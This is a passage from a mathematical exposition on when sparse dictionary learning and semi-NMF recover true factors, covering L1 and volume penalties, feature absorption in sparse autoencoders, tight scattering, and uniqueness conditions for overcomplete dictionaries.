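To find the facets, Abdolali and Gillis centre the data and look for a vector θ with xᵀθ ≤ 1 at every data point x and equality at as many as possible. Enumerating all facets can take exponential time, so their practical algorithm uses an integer program to extract one well-populated facet at a time. When the data are noisy, it counts the points within a tolerance γ of the facet. The algorithm outperformed earlier ones on synthetic data and hyperspectral images, including data far from sufficiently scattered. Its accuracy under noise depends on how widely the points spread over each facet, although the exact theorem does not require that spread.

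### Replacing the count with a penalty

Without a tolerance, noise makes counting useless, because a coefficient of 0.0001 costs as much as a coefficient of 10. Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, give this instability as one reason to replace the number of nonzeros by the sum of absolute values. They hold the atoms at length 1 and ask when the true dictionary minimises the result. For unit-norm atoms and nonnegative codes their criterion equals the norm-weighted L1 penalty,

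P = ‖w_1‖·‖h_1‖₁ + … + ‖w_r‖·‖h_r‖₁.

With separable codes, the truth is the unique minimiser of P for any dictionary with linearly independent atoms. Let W' = WQ⁻¹ and H' = QH be a competitor. Separability forces Q ≥ 0, so with t_j = ‖h_j‖₁, the total of new latent k is Σ_j Q_kj t_j. The penalty of the competitor is therefore

P' = Σ_k ‖w'_k‖ Σ_j Q_kj t_j = Σ_j t_j Σ_k ‖Q_kj w'_k‖.

Since W = W'Q, each true atom is w_j = Σ_k Q_kj w'_k. By the triangle inequality,

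P' ≥ Σ_j t_j ‖Σ_k Q_kj w'_k‖ = Σ_j t_j‖w_j‖ = P.

Equality requires all the nonzero terms Q_kj w'_k in each sum to point in the same direction. The new atoms are linearly independent, so each column of Q can have only one positive entry, and so Q only reorders and rescales the atoms.

In the two-latent example, whose codes are separable, P is 4 for the original factorization. The second factorization has one latent with total 4 on an atom of length 1 and another with total 2 on an atom of length √2, so its P is 4 + 2√2 ≈ 6.83.

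The proof uses separability only to make Q nonnegative. So for any codes, separable or not, the penalty rules out the nonnegative mixtures that plain semi-NMF always permits. Another factorization can have a penalty no higher than the true one's only if its mixing matrix has a negative entry, so that some new latent subtracts an old one.

### Why nested supports defeat both rules

The easiest subtraction occurs with nested supports. Take the "animal" and "dog" latents again, now numbered 1 and 2, with orthonormal atoms and the codes (1, 0) for a cat and (1, 1) for a dog. The true penalty is 2 + 1 = 3. The alternative keeps the atom w_1 for the cat and uses a merged atom w_1 + w_2 for the dog:

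```
        truth                merged
H  =  [ 1  1 ]       H' =  [ 1  0 ]
      [ 0  1 ]             [ 0  1 ]
```

The merged atom has length √2, so the penalty falls to 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41. The number of nonzeros falls too, from 3 to 2.

*Convex Sparse Matrix Factorizations* (2008) shows that, if the number of atoms is free, the smallest possible value of this penalty is the sum of the lengths of the data points. Giving each data point its own atom achieves this minimum. Here the lengths are 1 and √2, which sum to 2.41, so the merged factorization attains the minimum with only two atoms. The penalty does not reward reusing an atom across data points, so only the limit on the number of atoms forces reuse.

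With nested supports, the true factorization never minimises the norm-weighted L1 penalty, whatever the angle between the atoms. The merging step from the previous section replaces h_1 by h_1 − sh_2 and w_2 by w_2 + sw_1, for a small s > 0. This lowers the first term of the penalty by s‖w_1‖·‖h_2‖₁ and raises the second by less, because the triangle inequality is strict for atoms that aren't parallel.

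It never has the fewest nonzeros either. As s increases from zero, h_1 − sh_2 first reaches zero at some data point where latent 2 is active. With s at that value, the new latent keeps every zero of h_1 and gains at least one. If the ratio h_1/h_2 is the same at every dog, the new latent gains a zero at every dog. If the ratio varies, it may gain only one, so minimising the number of nonzeros still returns the wrong factors, but the codes change less.

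Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found this pattern in trained autoencoders and named it feature absorption. In a toy experiment, they trained an autoencoder with four latents on four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions. It recovered all four features when they were active independently. When one specific feature could occur only together with a more general one, the general feature's latent did not activate if the specific feature was present, and the atom of the specific feature's latent became the sum of both features.

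They also prove that partial merging lowers the plain L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction. At a data point where both features occur, complete merging lowers the plain penalty from 2 to 1, because this penalty ignores the length of the merged atom. The norm-weighted penalty falls only from 2 to 1.41. Weighting by decoder norm reduces the incentive to merge but does not remove it.

In an autoencoder trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that appeared to track words starting with "S" but was inactive on "short", where a latent specific to that word was active instead. The specific latent's atom had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, but the latent was about five times as active as the general one usually is, so it contributed about as much of that direction. Switching it off strongly reduced the model's tendency to name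 the right first letter, but had no significant effect when they first removed the "starts with S" component from its atom. Absorption occurred in every language-model autoencoder they tested, and changing the autoencoder's size or sparsity did not eliminate it. These dictionaries are overcomplete, but the merging step above needs only two atoms that aren't parallel.

If the fit may be inexact, a sparsity penalty can also erase the specific latents. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider a parent concept with k active children, such as "fruit" with "apple" and "pear", and a loss made of squared error plus λ times the number of active latents. One can obtain their boundary by comparing two costs. Coding each child separately costs λk. A single shared atom costs λ plus the error it leaves, which is α²k if each child differs from the shared direction by an orthogonal residual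 of length α. The shared atom is cheaper when

λ > α²k/(k − 1).

For α = 0.5, the boundary is 0.5 with two active children and 0.31 with five. In synthetic tests, the formula predicted the transition to within 15% in all 30 settings. Exact factorizations have no such transition, because a single shared atom cannot reproduce the differences between children.

### A true dictionary that is only a local minimum

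The L1 rule can fail even without any nesting. For the nine codes at a = 0.4 with orthonormal atoms, the true factorization has an L1 penalty of 9, while the least-volume competitor has a penalty of about 7.85. Counting zeros does recover the true factorization, which has 9 zeros to the competitor's 6.

The truth is still a local minimum of the penalty, which one can check by mixing slightly. Add ε·yᵀH to latent k, with y in the dual cone. The total of latent k rises by εΣ_j y_j t_j. To keep the reconstruction, each atom w_j gives up approximately ε·y_j·w_k, which shortens it by about ε·y_j‖w_k‖cos θ_jk, where θ_jk is the angle between atoms j and k. To first order the penalty changes by

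ε‖w_k‖ Σ_j y_j t_j (1 − cos θ_jk).

At a local minimum this is never negative. By duality, this means that for each k, the vector with entries t_j(1 − cos θ_jk) lies in the cone of the codes. Its k-th entry is zero, so it must be a nonnegative combination of codes in which latent k is off. If it lies strictly inside the cone of those codes, and they span all the other latents, the truth is a *sharp* local minimum, meaning that the penalty rises at least in proportion to the size of any small mixing.

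For orthogonal atoms, the entries are the totals of the other latents. If the latents are active independently, removing the data points where latent k is active does not change the others' averages, so the condition holds in a large sample. A nested pair violates the condition because the specific latent is never active where the general one is inactive.

The nine codes satisfy the condition easily. For the first latent, the vector is proportional to (0, 1, 1), which lies midway between the codes (0, 0.6, 0.4) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). The competing factorization also satisfies the condition, so both factorizations are sharp local minima. An algorithm that makes small improvements would stay at whichever it reached first.

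If the atoms are not orthogonal, the true codes may not even be a local minimum of the penalty. Suppose the codes are the nine at a = 0.2, which are sufficiently scattered, and the atoms have length 1, with a cosine of 0.9 between the first two and every other pair orthogonal. The vector for the first latent is now proportional to (0, 0.1, 1), which lies outside the cone of the codes. Replacing h_1 by h_1 + 0.4h_2 − 0.1h_3 keeps all the codes nonnegative and reduces the penalty from 9 to 8.90. Minimising volume still recovers the true factorization in this example.

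In a special case sufficient scattering also makes the L1 rule work. Suppose the true atoms are orthogonal and ‖w_k‖·‖h_k‖₁ has the same value p for every latent, and that the codes are sufficiently scattered once their totals are equal. Let V' be the competitor's scale-free volume from the previous section. Then

P' ≥ r(‖w'_1‖·‖h'_1‖₁ · … · ‖w'_r‖·‖h'_r‖₁)^(1/r) ≥ r(V')^(1/r) ≥ rV^(1/r) = rp = P.

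The steps use the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, Hadamard's inequality and the least-volume theorem. For the nine codes with orthonormal atoms, the L1 rule therefore succeeds when a < 1/3. Above 1/3, the competitor's penalty, 9√((1−2a)² + 2(1−a)²), is below 9, so the L1 rule starts to fail at the same value of a as the least-volume rule.

### What the signed theory adds

Results are similar for dictionary learning with codes of either sign. Gribonval and Schnass studied whether the true dictionary is a local minimum and whether other local minima exist. They showed that the true dictionary is typically a local minimum given about K log K data points for K atoms, if the atoms are not too similar and the coefficients are active independently with normally distributed values. Their two-dimensional simulations found no other local minima for most settings with sparse codes.

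Wu and Yu (2018), in *Local Identifiability of l1-minimization Dictionary Learning*, sharpened the local result to an almost necessary condition. If the absolute cosine between any two atoms is at most μ, the truth remains a local minimum with up to the order of 1/μ² active latents per data point, but generally not beyond that order.

*Unique Sharp Local Minimum in ℓ1-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning* (Wang, Wu and Yu, 2019) includes the case of nonnegative codes with a dictionary of any sign, which is the semi-NMF model. Suppose every pair of 100 atoms has the same positive cosine μ, and each data point uses 10 atoms chosen at random. If the coefficients are normally distributed and can have either sign, the true dictionary is a sharp local minimum of the ℓ1 objective only when μ is below about 0.29. If the coefficients are the absolute values of normal variables, it is a sharp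 local minimum for every μ between 0 and 1. The paper allows alternative dictionaries to have negative codes, so the result still holds when semi-NMF restricts them to nonnegative codes.

They also give an example in which the true dictionary is a local but not a global minimum. The dictionary is the 2×2 identity matrix, and each latent is active with probability 0.67, independently of the other. When both are active, their values are nearly equal or nearly opposite, so those data points lie close to the two diagonals. The average penalty is 10.74 for the true dictionary and 10.59 for one whose atoms lie along the diagonals. As with the nine codes, giving a combination its own atom lowers the penalty because the strengths vary together. In Gribonval and Schnass's simulations, the strengths are independent.

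Counting nonzeros is more reliable in such random models. Wang and colleagues cite a theorem by Spielman, Wang and Wright under which the true factorization globally minimises the number of nonzeros when coefficients are nonzero independently of one another and the nonzero values are normally distributed.

For the L1 penalty, Wang and colleagues prove that if the true dictionary is a sharp local minimum, it is the only sharp one, apart from changes of order and sign. One can therefore choose between the results of several runs by testing each for sharpness instead of taking the one with the lowest penalty. Their test perturbs the objective slightly and checks whether the minimum stays in place.

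The theorem assumes that different coefficients have zero probability of cancelling exactly in a fixed linear combination. Continuously distributed strengths satisfy this assumption, but the nine codes do not. At a = 0.4, the combination −0.4x_1 + 0.6x_2 + 0.6x_3 is zero at (0.6, 0.4, 0), so the theorem does not rule out their two sharp minima.

### How sparse is sparse enough

The proportion of zeros doesn't determine whether either rule works. Each row of the following table describes a case with orthonormal atoms in which exactly one third of the code entries are zero.

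| Codes | Fewest nonzeros | Smallest norm-weighted L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | Truth | Truth |
| Nine codes, a = 0.3 | Truth | Truth |
| Nine codes, a = 0.4 | Truth | Another factorization |
| Nine codes without the equal mixtures, a = 0.3 | Tie | Truth |
| (1, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) | Another factorization | Another factorization |

When the criterion is the number of zeros, codes are sparse enough if each latent is off at more data points than any valid mixture that includes it. Activation sizes matter only where they cancel exactly. For the norm-weighted L1 penalty, one pure data point per latent is enough, however many other data points use every latent at once. Without pure points, whether the codes are sparse enough depends on the latents' total activations, the angles between atoms and the positions of the zeros.

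Pure points are unlikely in a language model. An autoencoder with 16,384 latents that keeps 50 active on every token has none, although 99.7% of its code entries are zero. Both rules also fail if even one pair of concepts is nested, however rarely the other latents are active.

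## Penalising the size of both factors: an exact condition that brings the dictionary back

Sufficiently scattered codes guarantee that the least-volume rule finds the true factors, but they are not necessary. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell and colleagues study a different rule and prove a necessary and sufficient condition for it to find the true factors. They believe this is the first such condition for any form of semi-NMF. It depends on the angles between the dictionary's atoms as well as on the codes.

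### The model

The data are x = As, where A is the true dictionary, with linearly independent atoms, and s holds the true codes. Dorrell and colleagues call these codes sources and let them have either sign. An autoencoder turns x into latents z and reconstructs x exactly:

z = W_in x + b_in,  x = W_out z + b_out,  z ≥ 0.

Apart from the bias, the second equation is an exact semi-NMF with dictionary W_out. Of all the autoencoders that satisfy these constraints, the rule selects the one that minimises

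average of ‖z‖² + λ(‖W_in‖² + ‖W_out‖²),

where the squared norm of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries. As with any squared penalty on both factors, the loss sets the scale itself. The model comes from neuroscience, where z stands for firing rates and the penalties for the energy that neurons and synapses use.

The autoencoder recovers the sources if each latent depends on at most one source and every source has a latent. The bias shifts each source so that its lowest value is zero, so a recovered latent is a multiple of s_k − min s_k. Nonnegative codes that are sometimes zero are therefore recovered up to scale. If a source's average is closer to its highest value than to its lowest, the autoencoder instead encodes a multiple of max s_k − s_k, because this takes less activity. From here on, the sign of each source is chosen so that this doesn't happen, and sparse codes already have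 the right sign.

This notion of recovery is slightly looser than essential uniqueness because several latents can share a source. Two copies at 0.6 and 0.8 of the original strength have the same total penalty as one latent, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1.

### Why the problem is convex

Let Z be the matrix with one column of latents per data point. The problem is not convex in Z. Swapping two latents gives an equally good solution, but the average of the two solutions usually can't reconstruct the data.

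Dorrell and colleagues therefore work with the similarity matrix ZᵀZ, which contains the inner products between the latents of every pair of data points. Two similarity matrices can be averaged by placing their autoencoders side by side, with all the weights and latents of the first multiplied by √t and those of the second by √(1−t). The combined reconstruction is tx + (1−t)x = x, and the new similarity matrix and penalty are weighted averages of the old ones. The lowest penalty for the averaged matrix can't be higher than this averaged penalty, so the problem is convex in ZᵀZ and every local minimum is a global one.

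The same construction applies to the norm-weighted L1 penalty. For the nine codes at a = 0.4, that penalty had two sharp local minima, and the true factorization had the higher penalty of the two. With three spare latents, one could gradually scale down the true factorization while scaling up the other, and the penalty would fall throughout. The true factorization was therefore a local minimum only because the number of latents was limited to three.

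Convexity does not provide a fast algorithm here. Deciding whether a given matrix equals ZᵀZ for some nonnegative Z is NP-hard.

### Tight scattering

Every local minimum is global, so the true factorization is optimal if no small change improves on it. The important change to check is adding a weak latent that mixes several sources.

Let s̄ be the sources with their averages subtracted, Σ their covariance matrix and m_k the lowest value of s̄_k. Let G = AᵀA, which contains the inner products between the atoms. Encoding source k on its own with strength d_k costs

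d_k²(Σ_kk + m_k² + λ(G⁻¹)_kk) + λG_kk/d_k².

The terms in brackets are the source's variance, the bias that keeps the latent nonnegative and the encoder weights. The last term is the decoder weights. The best strength balances the two parts. Let D be the diagonal matrix with entries 1/d_k² at those strengths:

D_kk = √[(Σ_kk + m_k² + λ(G⁻¹)_kk) / (λG_kk)].

Now add a latent ε·wᵀs̄, with just enough bias to keep it nonnegative. For small ε, the total penalty changes by approximately

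ε²[(min wᵀs̄)² − wᵀFw],  where F = λDGD − λG⁻¹ − Σ,

and the minimum is over the data points. The term λDGD measures how much smaller the decoder weights can be when the new latent shares the work. Against this saving, λG⁻¹ is the cost of the extra encoder weights, Σ is the cost of the new latent's variance, and the squared minimum is the cost of its bias.

The sources are *tightly scattered* with respect to A if

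(min wᵀs̄)² > wᵀFw

for every w with at least two nonzero entries. The theorem states that the autoencoder recovers the sources if and only if they are tightly scattered. When the inequality is reversed for some w, the weak mixed latent lowers the penalty, so the true factorization is not optimal.

Dorrell and colleagues prove the other direction by showing that the true factorization is a local minimum and then using convexity. It also follows from a short calculation. Let M be the matrix that turns s̄ into the latents, apart from the bias, and let P = MᵀM. If the sources are tightly scattered, replacing each latent's bias cost by the corresponding value of F can only lower the total. The penalty is therefore at least

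λ·trace(PDGD) + λ·trace(P⁻¹G).

This expression is strictly convex in P and has its minimum at P = D⁻¹, where the true factorization attains it. Any mixed latent would make the inequality strict, so no mixed solution attains the minimum.

When F is positive definite, the condition requires the convex hull of the centred sources to contain the ellipse xᵀF⁻¹x = 1, or ellipsoid if there are more than two sources. Because the diagonal entries of F are m_k², the ellipse touches each line or plane where a source takes its lowest value. It may touch the boundary of the hull only at such points. The hull easily contains the ellipse when the data fill a rectangular box, but may not when corners of the box are missing.

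### The same codes with different dictionaries

The dictionary enters the ellipse through G, so changing only the atoms can change the outcome.

Consider six data points whose centred sources are

(1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1), (−1, 0), (−1, −1).

They form a square without the two corners where the sources have opposite signs. Each source has variance 2/3 and lowest value −1, and the covariance is 1/3. Take λ = 0.1 and atoms of length 1. If their cosine is 0.6, the off-diagonal entry of F is 1.094 + 0.094 − 0.333 = 0.854. The three terms come from the decoder, the encoder and the covariance, in that order. The next table shows the test for two mixtures at three cosines. The bias penalty must exceed wᵀFw in each case.

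| Cosine between atoms | F_12 | s_1 − s_2: bias cost, wᵀFw | s_1 + s_2: bias cost, wᵀFw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.33 | 1, 2.67 | 4, 1.33 | Mixed |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 1, 0.29 | 4, 3.71 | Recovered |
| 0.9 | 2.11 | 1, −2.23 | 4, 6.23 | Mixed |

All three rows have the same codes, so no condition on the codes alone can be exact for this rule. Turning the atoms towards each other stretches the ellipse towards the corners where both sources are high or both are low. These data fill those corners, so turning the atoms moderately helps, but turning them too far stretches the ellipse beyond the corners.

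Dorrell and colleagues observed both effects in simulations with two sources. On one dataset, the optimal autoencoder separated the sources when the atoms were orthogonal but mixed them when the atoms pointed in partly opposite directions. On another, orthogonal atoms led to mixing, and the optimal autoencoder separated the sources only once the atoms were aligned by a suitable amount.

Sparse codes are especially sensitive to alignment. Suppose two latents are either on or off, each is on at a fraction p < 1/2 of the data points, and both are on at a fraction p_11. If all four combinations occur and λ is small, the condition reduces to

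p_11/p − 1 ≤ cosine between the atoms < p_11/p.

The ratio p_11/p is the cosine between the two rows of codes, so the rule mixes two latents whose atoms are more alike than their codes. The mixing step from earlier sections shows why. Adding εh_2 to h_1 and subtracting εw_1 from w_2 changes the sum of the products ‖w_k‖·‖h_k‖₂, which the squared penalties approximately minimise when λ is small, by

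ε‖w_1‖·‖h_2‖₂·(cosine of the codes − cosine of the atoms).

These codes are separable, so the norm-weighted L1 penalty recovers them with any dictionary. Squared penalties mix two independent latents that are each on at 10% of data points if the cosine between their atoms exceeds about 0.1. For independent latents as rare as the most reproducible ones in GPT-2, the threshold would be about 0.0044, roughly a ninth of the typical cosine between random directions in that model. With random atoms, nearly half of all pairs of such latents would exceed this threshold. Squared penalties therefore seem a poor choice for recovering very sparse codes.

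Nested supports are a problem here too. If latent 2 is active only where latent 1 is, both h_1 + εh_2 and h_1 − εh_2 are nonnegative for small ε. To first order, these two changes have opposite effects on the penalty, so one of them lowers it unless both effects are zero. Changing the dictionary can at best make them zero.

### Orthogonal atoms and the range of the sources

In earlier work, which assumed orthogonal atoms, the condition involves only the sources. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, proved that the least-activity code with a fixed decoder norm represents independent sources in separate latents. They also assumed that the atoms are equally long, that the latents are linear in the sources, and that every source ranges from −a to a.

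Their proof depends on the bias. Independent sources sometimes take their most extreme values together, in every combination of signs, so a latent that mixes them with weights M_j1, M_j2, … needs a bias of a(|M_j1| + |M_j2| + …). Squaring this sum produces products of different weights, which add to the activity and disappear only if each latent uses a single source.

The argument doesn't require an assumption as strong as independence. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact condition for any finite dataset with orthogonal atoms. The matrix F then has m_k² on its diagonal and minus the covariances elsewhere, and λ drops out. The general formula gives the same matrix when G is diagonal.

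Whether encoding sources separately gives a smaller penalty than mixing them depends mainly on whether the sources reach their lowest values together. Suppose two uncorrelated sources need biases of 3 and 4 when encoded separately, for a total penalty of 3² + 4² = 25. If some data point has both sources at their lowest, a latent that adds them needs a bias of 7, for a penalty of 49. If no such data point exists and a bias of 4.5 is enough, the mixed latent's penalty is 20.25, so mixing is better.

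A single data point can therefore determine whether the optimal latents mix sources. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues built a dataset whose optimal latents each encoded one source, then removed one point at a corner, and the optimal latents became mixed. Across many random datasets, their inequality correctly predicted which would have mixed optimal latents, while a standard measure of statistical dependence did not.

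They also derive a simpler sufficient condition: each source should reach its lowest value both when any other source is at its highest and when that other source is at its lowest. The sources may otherwise be strongly correlated. They extend this result to penalties on the p-th power of activity for any p > 1. For p = 1, they can guarantee only that no mixed solution does better than the true one, so a mixed solution might tie with it.

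The sources can sometimes be recovered even when F has both positive and negative eigenvalues, although the paper states that they must then mix because an unbounded curve replaces the ellipse. Suppose the atoms are orthogonal and two on-off sources are each on at 25% of the data points and both on at 15%. F has eigenvalues of 0.15 and −0.025, but all four on-off combinations occur, so the simpler condition guarantees recovery. The inequality also holds in this case, so it is a safer test than the geometric picture.

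### When only rotations are possible

The second theorem in *Convex Efficient Coding* again gives a condition on the codes alone. If a penalty is strictly convex in the similarity matrix ZᵀZ, all its optimal solutions share the same similarity matrix. Two sets with the same number of latents and the same similarity matrix differ only by an orthogonal matrix O (a rotation or reflection). It remains to determine which O keep OZ nonnegative.

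If the codes are sufficiently scattered, only reorderings are possible, and the proof is nearly the same as for least volume. Each row of O again lies in C* and has length 1, so its entries add up to at least 1. The r row sums are the entries of O𝟏, which has the same length as 𝟏, so their squares add up to r and every row sum must be exactly 1. As before, each row must then lie along a coordinate axis, so O is a permutation matrix.

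Dorrell and colleagues weaken this requirement. The convex hull of the latents' values must contain an ellipse centred at their average and touch it only along the axis directions. The ellipse comes from a positive definite matrix F whose diagonal entries are the squared averages of the latents. The off-diagonal entries are free, and the condition holds if at least one choice of them works. The condition doesn't involve the dictionary. Dorrell and colleagues conjecture that it is also necessary.

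For the nine codes, uniqueness up to rotation holds exactly when a < 1/3, which is when the codes are sufficiently scattered. When a ≥ 1/3, the orthogonal matrix (2/3)J − I, where J is the matrix of ones, maps them to other nonnegative codes. For example, when a = 0.4, it maps (0.6, 0.4, 0) to (0.07, 0.27, 0.67).

Dorrell and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two simulated place cells, neurons that each fire around one location. The firing patterns were unique at first, but once the two locations were close enough to overlap, a rotation produced a different nonnegative pair with the same similarity matrix. The theorem guarantees that optimal solutions agree with one another, but it doesn't guarantee that they are true.

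### Assumptions behind the exact theorem

The convexity argument assumes more latents than data points, but the recovery theorem needs only one more latent than there are sources. If the true factorization is optimal among very wide autoencoders, it is also optimal among narrower ones that can represent it. If a mixed latent improves on the true factorization, one spare latent is enough to make the improvement.

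A more serious restriction is that the latents must be an affine function of the data, whereas a sparse autoencoder applies a ReLU. Whittington and colleagues originally left out the corresponding assumption, and a corrected version of their paper shows that their theorem fails without it. Their counterexample has two independent sources, s_1 and s_2, uniform between −1 and 1, and four latents, which are the positive and negative parts of (s_1 + s_2)/√2 and (s_1 − s_2)/√2. Every latent mixes both sources, and the average squared activity is 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear code with the same decoder norm. A ReLU encoder can compute this mixed code exactly.

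The theorem also applies only to this penalty, so we cannot infer from a failure of tight scattering whether least volume, fewest nonzeros or the L1 penalty would recover the dictionary.

Exact reconstruction also matters, because a rare data point can be the one that fills a corner. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues simulated four data points at the corners of a square, one of which occurred only 1% of the time. The autoencoder fitted all four points and separated the sources when the penalty on reconstruction error was strong, but left some error and mixed the sources when the penalty was weaker. *Convex Efficient Coding* extends tight scattering to inexact reconstruction, using a matrix D that must be found numerically and an ellipse that depends on the strength of the penalties. In a simulation, the same data led to separate sources under weak regularisation and mixed ones under strong regularisation.

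## More latents than dimensions: where conditions on the codes stop being enough

The theorems on least volume and the L1 penalty assumed linearly independent atoms. Sparse autoencoders usually have several times as many latents as dimensions, and then even separable codes can fail. Take three latents with the codes

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0).

For any three linearly independent atoms, minimizing either the number of nonzeros or the norm-weighted L1 penalty recovers the true factors. Now suppose the codes stay the same but the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, which all lie in a plane. The fourth data point, (1, 1), then has a second code, (0, 0, √2). This code uses one latent instead of two and has a total activation of √2 instead of 2, so minimizing either quantity selects it over the true code.

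### One data point, many codes

If the rows of H are linearly independent, the atoms span the same space as the data. With r > rank(X) they are therefore dependent, so some nonzero vector v satisfies Wv = 0. For any list c of n numbers,

W(H + vcᵀ) = WH,

and H + vcᵀ is a valid set of codes as long as it has no negative entries. In the example v = (1, 1, −√2), and the point (1, 1) has all the codes (1 − t, 1 − t, √2·t) with t between 0 and 1.

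These alternatives do not have the form QH. In the example, the first three codes stay the same, so Q would have to be the identity matrix, which would leave the fourth code unchanged too. The argument that alternatives must be related by a mixing matrix fails here because it requires canceling the dictionary from both sides of an equation, which is not valid when the dictionary has a null vector.

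When there are more latents than dimensions, more data does not by itself make the factorization unique. With independent atoms, the alternative factorizations had r(r − 1) degrees of freedom, regardless of the number of data points. Now each data point can add as many as r − rank(X) more, because its code can move along the null vectors independently of the other codes. For 4,096 latents and 768-dimensional activations, that is up to 3,328 per data point.

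Zeros in a code limit this movement. A code with support S is the only nonnegative code of its data point exactly when every nonzero null vector has a negative entry outside S. The point (1, 0) has only one nonnegative code, since both v and −v have a negative entry among the last two positions. The point (1, 1) has a code with support {1, 2}, but it also has other nonnegative codes, because −v is positive in the only position outside that support.

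Any invertible Q with QH ≥ 0 still gives an exact factorization, so the sparsity rules still fail when supports are nested. The least-volume rule can no longer distinguish between dictionaries, because det(WᵀW) is zero whenever the atoms are dependent.

### Why mean-centred activations always need an extra latent

Rank(X) atoms are enough only if Gillis and Kumar's half-space condition holds, meaning that all nonzero data points lie strictly on one side of some hyperplane through the origin. To see why, suppose the atoms are independent and let z = (W⁺)ᵀ𝟏. For any data point x, zᵀx is the sum of the entries of its code, which is positive unless x = 0. All the nonzero data therefore lie on one side of the hyperplane perpendicular to z. The converse follows from the algorithm described earlier, which adds a positive row to the others.

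Mean-centred activations always fail this test. They sum to zero, so the products zᵀx also sum to zero and cannot all be positive.

One can construct the extra latent by taking any mixed-sign factorization X = AB of size rank(X) and adding an atom equal to minus the sum of the others. The atoms then sum to zero, so adding the same number to every coefficient of a data point doesn't move the point. For example, with the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), the point (1, −2) has the coefficients (1, −2, 0), and adding 2 to each gives the nonnegative code (3, 0, 2).

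Centring the data also means that nonnegativity alone cannot determine the codes. Since WH𝟏 = X𝟏 = 0, the vector of the latents' total activations, H𝟏, lies in the null space of W. If every latent is active somewhere, all entries of H𝟏 are positive, so adding a positive multiple of it to any code gives another valid code for the same data point. No data point then has a unique code, even if its original code is sparse.

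With one extra latent, requiring the codes of each data point to sum to one can fix this. We can then append a row of ones to both X and W. The extended data have rank r and the extended atoms are linearly independent, so the mixing-matrix argument applies again. This is the older setting in which the atoms are the corners of a simplex around the data. With two or more extra latents, there are further null vectors that one constraint cannot remove.

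A sparse autoencoder subtracts a learned bias, which need not be the mean. A bias far outside the data would put every point on one side of a hyperplane, but it would also make the codes large, which the L1 penalty discourages. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that with enough latents and exact reconstruction, the best bias is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. Unless the median falls on a data point, the unit vectors from it towards the data sum to zero, so these centred data fail the test too.

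### What the L1 penalty does with spare latents

Dorrell studies the usual training loss, squared error plus an L1 penalty, for dictionaries of any size with nonnegative codes. He allows any nonnegative code for each data point, so the results describe the loss and don't account for the limits of an encoder.

Part of the earlier analysis carries over. Mixing latents slightly is possible with any dictionary, so an optimal solution must still resist it. If every latent is sometimes zero, Dorrell's condition is equivalent to the following: for each latent k, the vector with entries

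(average activation of latent j) · (1 − cos θ_jk)

must lie in the convex hull of the codes in which latent k is off. The corresponding condition without a bias required only that it lie in their cone. A nested pair still violates the condition unless the two atoms point in the same direction.

Dorrell tested the pairwise version of the condition on an autoencoder trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Among about 3,700 sufficiently active latents, none of the 14 million pairs violated it on the training distribution. Pairs did violate it when he applied the same autoencoder to French or German text, to code, or to other layers. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, and it considers only alternatives that mix latents. Passing it suggests that training found something close to a local optimum, but another dictionary might do equally well.

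However, the penalty for a given reconstruction is still smallest when each data point has its own atom, so with enough latents a globally optimal dictionary can have one atom for each ray of data leaving the bias. Dorrell trained 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, and only four became active, one for each arm. If the data are sums of a few underlying factors, a wide enough L1 autoencoder has a lower penalty with atoms for the sums than with atoms for the factors.

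Suppose the loss is squared error plus 2λ times total activation. A local optimum is then global if no data point has a residual longer than λ. If some residual is longer, adding a latent can reduce the loss. The number of latents and λ are therefore both part of the selection rule.

The same analysis explains why some latents come in opposite pairs. For data along a single line and small λ, Dorrell finds that one latent is optimal if the variable takes its lowest value more than half the time, and that two latents, with atoms w and −w, are optimal otherwise. The atoms sum to zero, so increasing both latents by the same amount doesn't change the reconstruction.

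### Spark: how many atoms can be dependent

The factors can be recovered only if different small groups of atoms cannot combine to give the same vector. The *spark* of a dictionary is the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent. The three atoms of the opening example have spark 3, because any two are linearly independent but the three together are dependent.

Suppose each code has at most k nonzeros. Two different codes for the same data point then differ by a nonzero null vector of the dictionary with at most 2k nonzeros. If the dictionary's spark exceeds 2k, no such vector exists, so each data point has at most one such code for that dictionary. In the example, the spark exceeds 2k for k = 1 but not for k = 2.

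The requirement is fairly weak, because almost every dictionary in d dimensions with more than d atoms has spark d + 1. In 768 dimensions, that would allow up to 384 active latents. But checking the spark of a particular dictionary is NP-hard, and a dictionary that meets the requirement can still have groups of atoms that are almost linearly dependent.

The largest absolute cosine between two atoms, the mutual coherence μ, gives a test that is easy to compute. Any p atoms of length 1 are independent if μ(p − 1) < 1, so with p = 2k the codes are unique if

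μ(2k − 1) < 1.

*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* gives the condition as μ(k − 1) < 1, which is too weak. The three atoms above have μ = 0.71 and satisfy it for k = 2, yet (1, 1) has two codes.

The correct test is very strict for wide dictionaries. A dictionary of 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions has a coherence of at least about 0.0325, so the test cannot guarantee uniqueness for more than 15 active latents. For random atoms, the largest cosine between two atoms is typically about 0.19, so the test guarantees uniqueness for at most three active latents.

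Nonnegative codes can be unique under a weaker condition than the spark condition. Two different k-sparse nonnegative codes can give the same point only if the dictionary has a nonzero null vector with at most k positive and at most k negative entries. For example, three unit-length atoms in the plane, 120 degrees apart, have only one null vector up to scale, (1, 1, 1), whose three entries have the same sign. Every point in the plane therefore has just one nonnegative code with at most two active latents, even though the spark is 3, which is too small for the spark condition.

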